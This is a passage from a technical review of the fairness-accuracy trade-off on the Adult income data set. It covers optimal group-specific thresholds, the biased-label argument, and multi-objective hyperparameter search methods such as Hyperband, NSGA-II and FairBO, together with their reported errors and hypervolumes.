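| 0.10 | 0.575 | 0.349 | 20.4% | 13.7% | 6.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.153 | 0.614 | 0.270 | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 | 1.4 |

Exact parity raises the error by 1.4 points here. Removing the first five points of the gap adds about 0.1 points of error, while removing the last seven adds 0.9, because few people with predicted probabilities near 50 per cent are left and more certain predictions have to be changed. The front is therefore convex, meaning that each further point removed from the gap adds at least as much error as the one before. Convexity also means that each point on the front can be reached with some value of λ, so a modeller can find the rule for any target gap by trying values of λ and halving the interval each time.

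This convenience may disappear when the choice is limited to one kind of model. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that a neural network's Pareto front may well be non-convex, and that minimising a weighted sum of error and unfairness then misses the points in the non-convex parts.

The rule also suggests a method that needs little computation, which is to train one model to estimate probabilities and then move the two thresholds. *A Confidence-Based Approach for Balancing Fairness and Accuracy* (2016) similarly uses a shifted decision boundary, and lists as an advantage that users can choose the trade-off after training. Sakata and Fukuchi tried to improve on such methods by also training the features so that moving the thresholds reduces accuracy less. They scored each method on Adult by its hypervolume, the area of error and gap values that its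 models dominate. Their method scored 0.801 and plain threshold adjustment 0.785, a difference too small to be convincing given standard deviations of about 0.04 over five runs. Plain threshold adjustment also had a higher average than the three methods that build the trade-off into training, which scored between 0.649 and 0.755.

### If the model may not see sex

The optimal rule needs to know whether a person is a man or a woman. Many models do not have this information, and in some settings the law may forbid using it to set thresholds. Such a model can still estimate the probability that a person is a woman from the other features. Repeating the derivation with these probabilities gives a single rule for everyone:

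select if p > 1/2 + (λ/2) × (P(man | features)/π₁ − P(woman | features)/π₀).

If the features determine sex completely, this rule is the same as the one with two thresholds. With λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.575 for a person recorded as a husband and about 0.349 for one recorded as a wife. It is 0.462 for someone who, given their features, is equally likely to be a man or a woman. If the features give no information about sex beyond the population shares, the two terms cancel and the threshold is 0.5.

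A model without access to sex can therefore never beat the best model with access, but it may come close when other features are good proxies for sex. On Adult, it should come closest for married people, whose role in the household almost determines their sex. For unmarried people it has to use weaker proxies such as occupation and hours, so it will sometimes lower the threshold for men and raise it for women by mistake. These mistakes reduce accuracy without narrowing the gap.

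A training method that rewards small gaps therefore pushes such a model to work out sex from proxies and use it.

### Where the front lies on Adult

Wilms and Heitz proved that group-specific thresholds are optimal along the whole front, including the points where some gap remains. If a rule does not use a threshold within some group, it must reject one member of that group while selecting another with a lower probability. Swapping those two decisions keeps the selection rate the same and improves accuracy, so the original rule was not on the front. The proof covers every possible way of turning features into decisions, so no training method can do better than these thresholds.

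Selecting the people above the threshold is not optimal for every fairness measure. Wilms and Heitz give the example of a treatment that helps sick patients but causes severe side effects in healthy ones. If fairness means equal average benefit, the best rule can be to treat the people least likely to be sick in one group, which lowers that group's average benefit to match the other's.

To find the front on Adult, they trained a logistic regression without the sex column on 5,000 people and used it to estimate probabilities for another 40,222. They then tried 100 thresholds for men combined with 100 for women and kept the pairs that no other pair dominated. They compared this front with the one found by PF-SMG, an algorithm by Liu and Vicente that trains models to reduce both the prediction loss and an approximation of the gap at once. PF-SMG also had no access to sex.

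The threshold front was clearly better. Access to sex cannot explain this at the most accurate end, where the best threshold is 0.5 for both groups. PF-SMG had learned only a blurred version of this threshold, in which people near it could fall on either side. At a gap of 0.05, PF-SMG had learned a lower threshold for one sex and a higher one for the other, much like the optimal rule, although it was not given anyone's sex. The formula for a model without access to sex predicts this. Wilms and Heitz expect the same of any method that searches for the front, but they describe their observation as anecdotal, and it comes from one algorithm on one data set. Their comparison also does not show how much of the difference at a gap of 0.05 comes from the blurring and how much from the missing information about sex.

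Their theory implies that the position of the front depends only on how the probabilities are distributed within each group. We do not need the features or even the labels to calculate it. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, turned this idea into a procedure. It starts with a list of people's probabilities and groups, divided into two parts:

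1. Choose a value of λ, and use the first part of the list to estimate the group shares and so the two thresholds.
2. Apply the thresholds to the second part. The estimated error is the average of 1 − p for the people selected and p for those rejected, and the estimated gap is the difference between the selection rates.
3. Choose a new λ by halving the interval that must contain the value for exact parity, and repeat until the gap is small enough.

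The points collected along the way trace the front. Sharma and colleagues proved that the estimates approach the true values as the list grows, if the probabilities are correct.

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for Adult, so they used estimates from a logistic regression. They compared the resulting curve with four other methods, averaging over five runs. Their curve had lower error at a given gap than three of the methods, as expected of a lower limit. The fourth, MIFPO, fell below it for demographic parity. They explain that MIFPO calculates a different lower bound, which almost any front obtained from the data would stay above, so a large distance from it is a poor measure of how much improvement is still possible.

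This explanation is reasonable, but the estimate for Adult depends on the logistic regression's probabilities. If the model is overconfident, the calculated errors will be too low. If its probabilities are right on average but miss patterns that a better model could find, the calculated errors will be too high, and the better model could have an error below the supposed limit. This second case is plausible because gradient boosting was more accurate than logistic regression on Adult in the comparison by Besse and colleagues. The curve is therefore a useful benchmark for Adult, but not a proven minimum.

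### The argument that biased labels create the trade-off

All of these results measure error against the recorded labels. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) argued that this can make fairness appear to reduce accuracy when it does not. Suppose that the labels record past hiring decisions, that managers were biased against women, and that equal shares of men and women were in fact qualified. A model that selects a smaller share of women than of men must then be wrong about at least one of the groups. Making it select equal shares can make it more accurate about who is qualified. But researchers who test it against the managers' decisions will count many of its corrections as mistakes.

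They acknowledge that parity does not guarantee greater accuracy, because a model that selects people at random also satisfies parity. To see what happens in practice, they simulated data with both biased and correct labels. They also took the COMPAS records on criminal defendants, treated the recorded reoffending as correct, removed records until the base rates were equal, and added biased labels. Then they trained ordinary and fair classifiers on the biased labels.

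When they tested the classifiers on the biased labels, fairer classifiers were sometimes less accurate, as in most other studies. On the correct labels, the fair classifiers were more accurate than the ordinary one, and their advantage grew with the amount of bias. In a further test, they kept the different base rates in COMPAS. Fairness then reduced accuracy even on the correct labels, and improved it only once they had added enough bias.

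The experiments are less convincing than the argument because the simulations had the key assumption built in. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper in 2019 because the reviewers thought its ideas were more interesting than those of most papers, even though they found the experimental validation lacking. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, later supplied a test on real data, using a school performance data set with both biased and unbiased labels. Models trained on the biased labels showed the usual trade-off when tested on those labels, but fairness and accuracy rose together when the models were tested on the unbiased labels. The methods that looked best on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones.

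The type of bias also matters. Wick and colleagues ran a second experiment with selection bias, in which the training set contained too few positive examples from the disadvantaged group. Two fairness methods that enforced parity on this training set overcorrected and became unfair to the other group. A third method, which enforced parity on a separate unlabelled sample without this bias, did not overcorrect. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines these results and argues that we should expect label bias and selection bias to behave differently. It finds that reweighing, which gives some training examples more weight than others, corrects selection bias but not label bias.

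### Does the argument apply to Adult?

The label in Adult is an income that someone reported to a survey interviewer, not a manager's or official's judgement of what the person deserved. If label bias explained the whole difference in base rates, about 3,150 women recorded as earning 50,000 dollars or less would actually have earned more. The survey would then have misrecorded 64 per cent of about 4,919 high-earning women, while recording men correctly. Errors on this scale, and only for women, are very hard to believe.

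If the task is to predict recorded income, the trade-off on Adult is therefore real. Wick and colleagues would probably not object, since they write that their conclusions do not apply where their assumptions fail, and that the practitioner has to judge whether those assumptions hold.

The answer is less clear if income stands in for something else, such as loan repayment or skill. If employers paid women less than equally skilled men, income would be a biased measure of skill even if every respondent had reported it correctly. Selecting more women could then make the model better at identifying skilled people while its measured accuracy fell. The size of the improvement would depend on how much of the pay gap comes from discrimination rather than from differences in hours, occupation and experience, some of which may also result from discrimination. Adult has no label for skill or repayment,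 so nobody can use it for the kind of comparison that *ABCFair* made.

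## Search methods that minimise error and the gap together

The tuning experiments on Adult search for hyperparameters that produce a network with both a low error and a small parity gap. For each configuration, the search program trains a network and measures its error and gap on the validation set. Another way to narrow the gap is to train a network once and then move its thresholds for men and women, but these experiments leave the threshold at 0.5.

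No formula links the hyperparameters to error and the gap, so the program has no gradient, the slope a training algorithm uses to decide which way to shift each weight. The number of layers must be a whole number, the gap jumps whenever a person's prediction flips, and the same configuration gives different results from different starting weights. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) therefore classes tuning as a black-box problem, in which the only way to evaluate a configuration is to try it, and each trial is slow and noisy.

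### The ten hyperparameters

Schmucker, Donini and colleagues set up this search for Adult in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Hyperparameter Optimization with Application to Fairness* (2020) and used it again in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving* (2021). The search space has ten dimensions, four of which are layer widths:

| Hyperparameter | Range | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 1 to 4 | even |
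| Width of layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2 to 32 units each | logarithmic in 2020, even in 2021 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.000001 to 0.1 | logarithmic |
| Initial learning rate | 0.000001 to 0.01 | logarithmic |
| First Adam parameter | 0.001 to 0.99 | logarithmic |
| Second Adam parameter | 0.001 to 0.99 | logarithmic |
| Tolerance for stopping | 0.00001 to 0.01 | logarithmic |

The Adam algorithm adjusts the network's weights using running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. Its two parameters set how slowly older values fade from these averages. The tolerance sets how small the improvement in the network's loss must become before training ends early. Training lasts at most 200 epochs, or passes through the training data.

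The scale of the learning rate matters because most methods begin with random draws. On a linear scale, 90 per cent of the learning rates drawn would be above 0.001. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter of them fall into each tenfold range, so very small rates are tried more often. A network with one layer does not use the other three widths, so many points in the search space describe the same network.

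### Random search and the hypervolume

Random search draws configurations independently, trains each network in full and discards the dominated ones. Because the draws are independent, many computers can run them at once. Random search also needs fewer trials than the size of the search space suggests. If 5 per cent of configurations are good enough, the probability that 60 draws include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, however many dimensions the space has. But random search doesn't use earlier results to choose new configurations, so later draws are no better on average than earlier ones.

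Researchers usually compare random search with other methods by hypervolume, which summarises a whole front in a single number. They pick a reference point that is worse than any useful model, such as an error of 1 and a gap of 1. Each model dominates the rectangle between its own scores and that point, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once.

Suppose that a search finds the invented models A, B and D from the first section, as well as the majority-class classifier. The area divides into vertical strips:

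| Errors from | to | Smallest gap on offer | Height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.148 | 0.155 | 0.170 (A) | 0.830 | 0.006 |
| 0.155 | 0.176 | 0.120 (B) | 0.880 | 0.018 |
| 0.176 | 0.239 | 0.050 (D) | 0.950 | 0.060 |
| 0.239 | 1 | 0 (majority class) | 1 | 0.761 |

The hypervolume is 0.845. The majority-class classifier alone would score 0.761, so a search that found nothing useful would still reach 90 per cent of that. Removing model B from the front lowers the hypervolume by only 0.001. With a reference point of 0.25 for error and 0.20 for the gap, the same front would score 0.0135, and B would account for 8 per cent of that score.

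A front that is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere always has the larger hypervolume. If two fronts cross, the choice of reference point can determine which has the larger hypervolume. Karl and colleagues recommend putting the objectives on a common scale first, and complain that most papers on tuning ignore the issue or handle it ad hoc. In 2021, Schmucker and colleagues replaced each score by its quantile among all the scores, so stretching a scale doesn't change the result. They also pooled the results of all their runs into one reference front, since nobody knows the true front for Adult, and reported how far each method fell short of it.

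### Combining the two scores into one

Bayesian optimisation does learn from earlier trials. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried configuration, this surrogate model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger in regions with few trials. The program then tries the configuration with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, f*:

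EI = (f* − μ)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (f* − μ)/σ.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. A configuration can have a high expected improvement because its predicted score is good or because the prediction is very uncertain.

This procedure needs one score per configuration, and scalarisation supplies it. In the simplest version, which Schmucker and colleagues call random weights, each step of the search goes as follows:

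1. Draw two random weights, w₁ and w₂, that add up to 1.
2. Compute w₁ × error + w₂ × gap for every configuration tried so far.
3. Fit the surrogate to these sums and try the configuration with the highest expected improvement.

Changing the weights at each step points the search at different parts of the front. ParEGO, an older method by Joshua Knowles, also draws random weights but combines the scores differently:

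max(w₁ × error, w₂ × gap) + ρ(w₁ × error + w₂ × gap).

It first rescales both objectives to between 0 and 1. The constant ρ is small, so the larger weighted score largely determines the result, and the second term mainly breaks ties. Schmucker and colleagues also tried a formula by Golovin and Zhang, minⱼ(max(0, yⱼ/wⱼ))ⁿ for n objectives. If each yⱼ measures the improvement over the reference point, the average value of this formula over random directions is proportional to the hypervolume.

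### Why a weighted sum misses part of the front

When models are plotted with error on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the weights. The model with the smallest sum is the last one this line touches as it slides towards the origin. If the front bulges towards the origin, every model on it is the last one for some slope. If the front has a dent, the models inside it are never last, because the line always touches a model at one side of the dent later.

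Three invented models show this:

| Model | Error | Gap | Sum with weight 0.80 on error | With 0.75 | With 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.150 | 0.180 | 0.156 | 0.1575 | 0.159 |
| Q | 0.185 | 0.100 | 0.168 | 0.1638 | 0.1595 |
| R | 0.210 | 0 | 0.168 | 0.1575 | 0.147 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. P has the lowest weighted sum when the weight on error is above 0.75, and R has the lowest when it is below. Q never has the lowest sum, because at Q's gap of 0.10 the straight line from P to R has an error of 0.177, which is lower than Q's.

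ParEGO's main term can select Q because its lines of equal score are right-angled corners, which fit into a dent in the front. If we measure error and the gap from their best available values (0.150 and 0) and put a weight of 0.7 on error, the larger of the two weighted distances is 0.054 for P, 0.030 for Q and 0.042 for R. The term favours the lowest of these, so it selects Q. Schmucker and colleagues (2021) write that scalarisation in general captures only some shapes of front. This seems too broad, because the kind of formula in ParEGO's main term can reach every optimal solution with suitable weights, as Karl and colleagues explain.

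A lender could also beat Q by choosing between P and R at random for each applicant. Using P with probability 5/9 gives a gap of 0.10 and an expected error of 0.177. However, the lender might then accept an applicant one day and reject the same applicant on another, which Perrone and colleagues count as a drawback of fairness methods that randomise.

The dent matters because Schmucker and colleagues found a concave front on Adult. Theory predicts a convex front for the best possible rules, but those rules can use any thresholds for men and women. The search covers only the networks that its ten hyperparameters can produce, all with a threshold of 0.5, so its front can be concave. A search guided by weighted sums may still find models in the dent by chance, since it keeps every non-dominated network it trains. Weighted sums remain common. *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in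 AutoML* (2026), which includes Adult among its data sets, uses one to guide its search.

### Stopping poor configurations early

Both random search and ordinary Bayesian optimisation train every network in full, even those that are clearly failing after a few epochs. Successive halving starts many networks, trains them briefly, and gives more training only to the best. Despite its name, it usually keeps a third of them at each stage. With a maximum of 200 epochs, one run looks like this:

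| Stage | Networks | Epochs each has had by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | about 2.5 |
| 2 | 27 | about 7.4 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22 |
| 4 | 3 | about 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 200 |

Each stage takes about 200 epochs if training restarts from scratch, so the whole run takes about 1,000 epochs, compared with 16,200 for training all 81 networks fully. The run may discard networks that learn slowly but end up performing well. Hyperband reduces this risk by adding four runs that start with fewer networks and train them for longer. These runs start with 34 networks trained for about 7 epochs each, 15 for 22, 8 for 67, and 5 for the full 200.

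With two objectives, the program needs a rule for choosing the best third of configurations. In 2020, Schmucker and colleagues gave each configuration its own 100 random pairs of weights and ranked it by its lowest scalarised score. If the score is a weighted sum, one of the 100 pairs will probably put almost all the weight on the smaller of the error and the gap, so the lowest sum is close to that smaller value. Model A would score about 0.15, and the majority-class classifier about 0.002. The rule therefore strongly favours small gaps, even in networks that have learned nothing. The 2021 paper similarly criticises linear schemes for concentrating on the objective with the smallest values.

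Any rule that judges networks early in training has a related problem with parity, since a barely trained network may have a small gap simply because it predicts the same label for nearly everyone.

Hyperband also wastes time, because no network can move to the next stage until all the others in its stage have finished. Asynchronous successive halving removes this wait. Whenever a processor becomes free, the program searches the stages from the top down for a network that is in the best third of those finished at its stage and has not yet moved up. If it finds one, it trains that network further; otherwise, it starts a new random configuration. For Adult, Schmucker and colleagues used four processors and checked networks after 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 epochs. The method occasionally promotes the wrong network, because a network may move up before stronger competitors have finished.

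### Ranking without weights

Non-dominated sorting ranks configurations without combining their scores. The non-dominated configurations form the first front. The program removes them, and the non-dominated ones among the rest form the second front. It repeats this until no configurations remain. Configurations in earlier fronts rank above those in later fronts.

Suppose the program has six models, the invented models A to E and the majority-class classifier, and must keep three. Other models dominate C and E, which form the second front. The remaining four form the first front, so the program must also drop one of them.

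NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, breaks such ties by crowding distance. For each objective, it sorts the models on the front, rescales their scores to run from 0 to 1, and measures the distance between each model's two neighbours. It adds up these distances, gives the models at the extremes an infinite value, and prefers the largest totals. Here the extremes are A and the majority-class classifier. B's distances are 0.31 for error and 0.71 for the gap, or 1.01 when added before rounding. D's are 0.92 and 0.71, or 1.63 in total. NSGA-II therefore drops B, which is close to A.

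The epsilon-net rule has the same purpose. It starts with one model and repeatedly adds the model farthest from its nearest chosen neighbour. Starting from A, it adds the majority-class classifier and then D, so it also drops B. Both rules spread the search along the front, but they also keep its least useful end. The majority-class classifier has the smallest possible gap, so NSGA-II always keeps it as an extreme unless a more accurate model also has no gap.

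In 2021, Schmucker and colleagues put these two ranking rules into asynchronous successive halving, which still draws new configurations at random. *MO-DEHB* (Awad, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also uses evolution to generate new configurations, and its tests included the same Adult task. The method combines three promising configurations into a mutant, mixes the mutant's settings with those of an existing configuration, and trains a classifier with the resulting settings. The new configuration replaces the existing one if it lies on a better front. If both lie on the same front, the method keeps the one that contributes more to the hypervolume.

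Evolutionary methods can explore non-convex Pareto fronts but scale poorly to large neural networks, according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). This limit matters little for networks whose layers have at most 32 units.

*Multi-objective Hyperparameter Optimization with Expert Priors* (Basu, Alipour and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a method called PriMO. It begins with asynchronous successive halving and non-dominated sorting, then switches to Bayesian optimisation with random weights. Users can also state where they expect the best settings for each objective to be. PriMO multiplies the expected improvement of a configuration by the user's prior probability for it, raised to the power exp(−n²/d), after n steps in a space of d dimensions. With ten dimensions, this power falls from 1 to 0.08 after five steps, so a wrong guess soon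 loses its influence. The main tests measured error and training cost, not fairness. Few people could say which learning rates give a small parity gap, though an expert may have a good idea of which ones give accurate networks.

### Putting the limit inside the search

FairBO, the method of Perrone and colleagues, looks for one model instead of a front. The user sets a tolerance ε, and the program seeks the lowest error among configurations with a gap of at most ε. It fits one Gaussian process to the errors and another to the gaps, and tries the configuration that maximises

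EI(x) × P(gap(x) ≤ ε).

The expected improvement is relative to the best model found so far that meets the limit. Suppose that this model has an error of 0.170, the tolerance is 0.1, and the program is considering two configurations:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error (standard deviation) | 0.155 (0.010) | 0.168 (0.010) |
| Expected improvement | 0.0153 | 0.0051 |
| Predicted gap (standard deviation) | 0.150 (0.030) | 0.080 (0.030) |
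| Probability of meeting the limit | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.0007 | 0.0038 |

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would choose X, which promises three times the improvement. FairBO chooses Y, because X would probably break the limit.

The search begins with five random configurations. If none meets the limit, there is no fair model to improve on, so the program maximises only the probability of meeting the limit until it finds one. For several fairness measures, it can multiply the probabilities of meeting each limit. This treats the predictions as independent, which is a simplification because accurate networks tend to have large gaps on Adult.

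A limit on the gap also avoids the geometric problem with weighted sums. Setting ε = 0.1 excludes P, and Q has a lower error than R, so the method picks Q, which no weights could select.

### Choosing the tolerance before or after the search

Tuning for parity alone would be pointless, since a classifier that always predicts the majority class already achieves it. *Talking Trees* (2025), which tuned decision trees on Adult, concludes that a workable fairness objective needs a constraint on accuracy, a combined score or a Pareto front. Someone therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for parity, either before or after seeing the options.

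Perrone and colleagues argue for setting a limit on the gap before the search when a law or regulation already defines the acceptable range, because a search for the whole Pareto front spends much of its budget on models outside that range. When they tuned random forests on Adult, two methods that sought the whole front found better fronts overall than a search with a fixed limit, but worse models within the limit.

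Schmucker and colleagues reply that users often don't know the right tolerance in advance. If users change it from 0.1 to 0.05, a Pareto front already contains suitable models, while FairBO would have to search again. Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, add that the achievable range depends on the data and the model, so a tolerance chosen without knowing that range may be impossible to meet or needlessly loose. They accept that a constrained search is more efficient when the limits are clear, but think the limits are rarely clear when several fairness measures conflict.

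Robertson and colleagues' method searches for a front over one performance measure and four fairness measures. The people involved then examine the conflicts between the measures, agree on weights and pick the model with the lowest weighted sum. In an invented law school case, a university and its diversity committee first gave half the weight to performance and half to demographic parity. After seeing that this could admit more unqualified students, they moved some of the weight on parity to a measure of individual fairness. A weighted sum can never pick a model in a dent in the front, even when the search has found it, but Robertson and colleagues note that users could replace the sum with a more complex function.

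Jiang, Huang and Li (2026) argue in *Do We Really Need to Approach the Entire Pareto Front* that a user deploys only one model, so a small budget may be better used to find one good compromise than to approximate the whole front. With ten objectives, even a coarse covering of the front needs 220 points. But an equally coarse covering needs only four points when there are two objectives, so the argument is much weaker for error and the parity gap on Adult.

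Some approaches are intermediate. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) asks the user to pick a favourite from a few options during the search, estimates the user's preferences from the answers, and concentrates on the part of the front that matches them. *ParetoChat* (2026) provides a language-model interface for this kind of interactive search. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) tries a grid of weights, keeps the non-dominated configurations, then rejects those whose error exceeds a tolerance.

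For small networks on Adult, choosing the largest acceptable parity gap after the search seems the better default, because each network trains quickly and the Pareto front shows how much accuracy would be lost at each limit. The case for setting the limit before the search is stronger when the person choosing has an interest in the result. A lender who sees the whole front, for example, can pick the limit that suits its profits and justify it later.

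Neither order removes the effect of luck, so a network with a measured gap just under 0.1 may well have a true gap above 0.1. Karl and colleagues warn that noise makes the whole front look better than it is, and recommend computing the final front on separate test data. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses statistical tests to choose settings that keep one risk below a limit while minimising another. On Adult, such a test would require the measured gap to be far enough below the tolerance that chance is an unlikely explanation.

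## Experiments: what searches over small networks found on Adult

Researchers tuning small networks on Adult have found models with a parity gap of at most 0.1 and an error of about 0.166. The logistic regression in the Fairlearn tutorial has a lower error, 0.148, but a wider gap, 0.177. Narrowing the gap to 0.1 by tuning therefore loses roughly two of the nine points of accuracy that an ordinary model gains over the majority-class classifier.

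Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Schmucker and colleagues, published in 2020 and 2021. Both are old for machine learning research, and newer work on Adult mostly uses other models.

| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small networks and boosted trees | Small networks |
| Data | Random 70% for training, 30% for validation | The same |
| Longest training | 200 epochs (256 rounds for trees) | 200 epochs |
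| Runs of each search | 5 | 10 |
| Length of a run | About an hour | 30 minutes with four parallel workers |

Neither study held out a test set. Each search picks the network with the lowest validation error within the limit, and the studies report that same error, so the published errors are probably a little too low.

The 2020 study plots the fronts its searches found. For networks, the axis labels run from 0.14 to 0.24 for error and from 0 to 0.25 for the gap. This suggests the searches covered most of the range between an ordinary accurate model and one that selects no one. For boosted trees, the error labels start at 0.16 and the gap labels stop at 0.10. The best boosted trees with a gap of at most 0.1 have an error of 0.159, so this plot probably leaves out trees that are more accurate but have larger gaps.

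### The best networks with a gap of at most 0.1

Schmucker and colleagues compared searches by the most accurate network that each run found with a gap of 0.1 or less. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these networks' validation error across runs. All the rows are from the 2021 study except the last, which is from 2020.

| Search | Error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.166 | 0.005 |
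| Successive halving with random weights | 0.166 | 0.001 |
| Successive halving with ParEGO's formula | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Successive halving with Golovin and Zhang's formula | 0.164 | 0.002 |
| Successive halving with NSGA-II's ranking | 0.165 | 0.003 |
| Successive halving with the epsilon-net rule | 0.166 | 0.004 |
| FairBO, with the limit set in advance | 0.167 | 0.017 |
| Hyperband with random weights | 0.168 | 0.002 |

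The choice of search made almost no difference. The first six averages differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, or about 44 people in a validation set of 14,650. Golovin and Zhang's formula has the lowest error, 0.2 points below random search, but the standard error of that difference over ten runs is about 0.17 points, so chance could easily explain it.

FairBO was given the fairness limit from the start and could focus its search on it, but its average error was no lower than that of the other methods. Its standard deviation was much larger than theirs, which one or two bad runs out of ten could explain.

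The type of model mattered more than the search method. In the 2020 study, Hyperband with random weights reached an error of 0.159 with boosted trees, 0.9 percentage points lower than with networks. The difference was similar with FairBO, which reached 0.160 with boosted trees and 0.167 with networks. Someone who only wants an accurate model with a gap below 0.1 would gain more from switching to boosted trees than from improving the search over networks.

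### Whole fronts and computing time

The searches differ slightly more when compared across the whole front. By hypervolume, the two methods that rank configurations without weights, NSGA-II and the epsilon-net rule, did best on Adult in 2021. Golovin and Zhang's formula came next, slightly ahead of random weights, and ParEGO's formula came last. Random search was competitive at the very start, because it trains every network in full, and again at the end of the 30 minutes. Schmucker and colleagues conclude from all their tasks, which also included image and language models, that ranking without weights performs better by a large margin. On Adult the advantage looks modest, and it did not lead to better networks at a gap of 0.1.

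The 2020 study claimed that its Hyperband searches found better fronts about ten times faster than Bayesian optimisation. This comparison favoured Hyperband, which could train networks on several workers at once. In a version that Schmucker and colleagues published in 2021, every method ran on a single worker. Hyperband still reached larger hypervolumes sooner, but random search was "surprisingly competitive".

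Part of the reason is that some Bayesian methods take a long time to choose each configuration. Schmucker and colleagues timed this step on simple artificial functions with two inputs and two objectives:

| Method | Seconds to choose the next trial |
|---|---|
| Random search | 0.01 |
| Random weights | 2 to 3 |
| ParEGO | 19 to 23 |
| PESMO | 31 to 43 |
| smsEGO | 276 to 305 |

PESMO chooses networks to reduce uncertainty about where the front lies, and smsEGO chooses them to enlarge the hypervolume. At nearly five minutes per choice, smsEGO could test only about a dozen networks in an hour. That delay might be acceptable if each model took a day to train, but the networks for Adult train quickly. When Schmucker and colleagues gave each method 80 trials on Adult, regardless of time, the hypervolumes were very similar.

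Awad and colleagues later repeated the network task with their evolutionary method, MO-DEHB, and six other searches. They ran each search ten times, with a limit of 24 hours and 273 trials. They measured how far each search's hypervolume fell short of the front formed by all the runs together, and reported the logarithm of that shortfall. Converted back to ordinary numbers, the results on Adult are:

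| Search | Logarithm of the shortfall | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| MO-DEHB (both versions) | −1.932 | 0.0117 |
| Random search | −1.919 | 0.0120 |
| AGE-MOEA | −1.898 | 0.0126 |
| NSGA-III | −1.890 | 0.0129 |
| MOEA/D | −1.889 | 0.0129 |
| SMAC | −1.882 | 0.0131 |
| qNParEGO | −1.864 | 0.0137 |

MO-DEHB's lead over random search is larger than chance would explain, since the standard deviations are at most 0.004 on the logarithmic scale. But the lead is only about 0.0004 of hypervolume, out of a possible maximum of about 1. Awad and colleagues call MO-DEHB's performance on Adult exceptional, which is true of its rank but not of the size of its lead. Random search beat the other five methods, three evolutionary and two Bayesian, which supports the 2020 and 2021 findings that it is hard to beat on this task.

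### Comparison with methods designed for fairness

Tuning leaves the training procedure unchanged and only chooses its settings. Other methods build fairness into the training or alter the data. Schmucker and colleagues compared their networks with five such methods, again taking the most accurate model with a gap of at most 0.1:

| Method | What it does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| FERM | Adds a fairness constraint to training | 0.164 |
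| SMOTE | Removes the sex column and rebalances the data | 0.178 |
| Zafar and colleagues' method | Adds a different fairness constraint to training | 0.187 |
| FERM pre-processing | Transforms the data before training | 0.228 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Trains against a second model that tries to predict sex | 0.237 |

The tuned networks, with errors of 0.164 to 0.167, match FERM and beat the other four methods, so Schmucker and colleagues call tuning very competitive. The same figures for these five methods, to three decimal places, appear in the 2020 study and in the FairBO paper by Perrone and colleagues. The later papers probably reused the earlier results, so the three tables should count as one comparison.

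Adversarial debiasing has the same error as always predicting the majority class, which Perrone and colleagues report is about 0.763 accurate. The adversarially trained models had therefore learned nothing useful about income, or had lost whatever they learned. But Perrone and colleagues found that adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, and they obtained better models on Adult by tuning those settings with FairBO.

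Zhao and Gordon's adversarially trained network also had a much smaller gap (0.032) at the same error as the tuned networks (0.166). Their network was much larger than the tuned ones, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a well-trained adversarial network can do better than tuning alone.

The methods being compared also use different kinds of model. The three that build fairness into training adjust a linear model, while the tuned models are networks and trees, which can fit more complicated patterns. Perrone and colleagues provide a fairer test by using FairBO to tune a linear model. Its error was 0.175 (standard deviation 0.007), compared with 0.164 (standard deviation 0.010) for FERM. With similar models, FERM's explicit constraint was therefore about one percentage point more accurate than tuning, although the standard deviations leave some doubt. FERM also had a lower error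 than the tuned linear model on two other data sets, German credit records (0.185 against 0.196) and COMPAS (0.285 against 0.307).

The limit of 0.1 also puts some of the fairness methods at a disadvantage. Perrone and colleagues note that methods built for a particular kind of model tended to produce smaller gaps than the limit required. A model with a gap of 0.03 has usually given up more accuracy than one with a gap of 0.099, but in the table both count equally as meeting the limit. Comparing errors at equal gaps would be more informative. FERM may have been at a further disadvantage, since Perrone and colleagues describe it as designed for equal opportunity, not demographic parity.

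Tuning still has practical advantages. It works with any kind of model and any fairness measure, and it doesn't need a person's sex when the finished model makes a prediction. It can also be combined with the other methods, because they have their own settings to tune.

### A stricter limit of 0.05

Random search looks much weaker in the experiments by Perrone and colleagues, who set the limit at 0.05. Their main results on Adult are for random forests. They compared random search, FairBO and ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which optimises only for accuracy. They started each method from the same five random configurations and repeated the comparison ten times.

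FairBO found a good forest within the limit about five times faster than random search. In one run shown in detail, ordinary Bayesian optimisation kept trying accurate forests with large gaps and never found one within the limit. Random search found forests within the limit, but they were no more accurate than always predicting low income, while FairBO found more accurate ones. Perrone and colleagues report similar results for networks and boosted trees, and expect all the methods to find similar models given enough trials.

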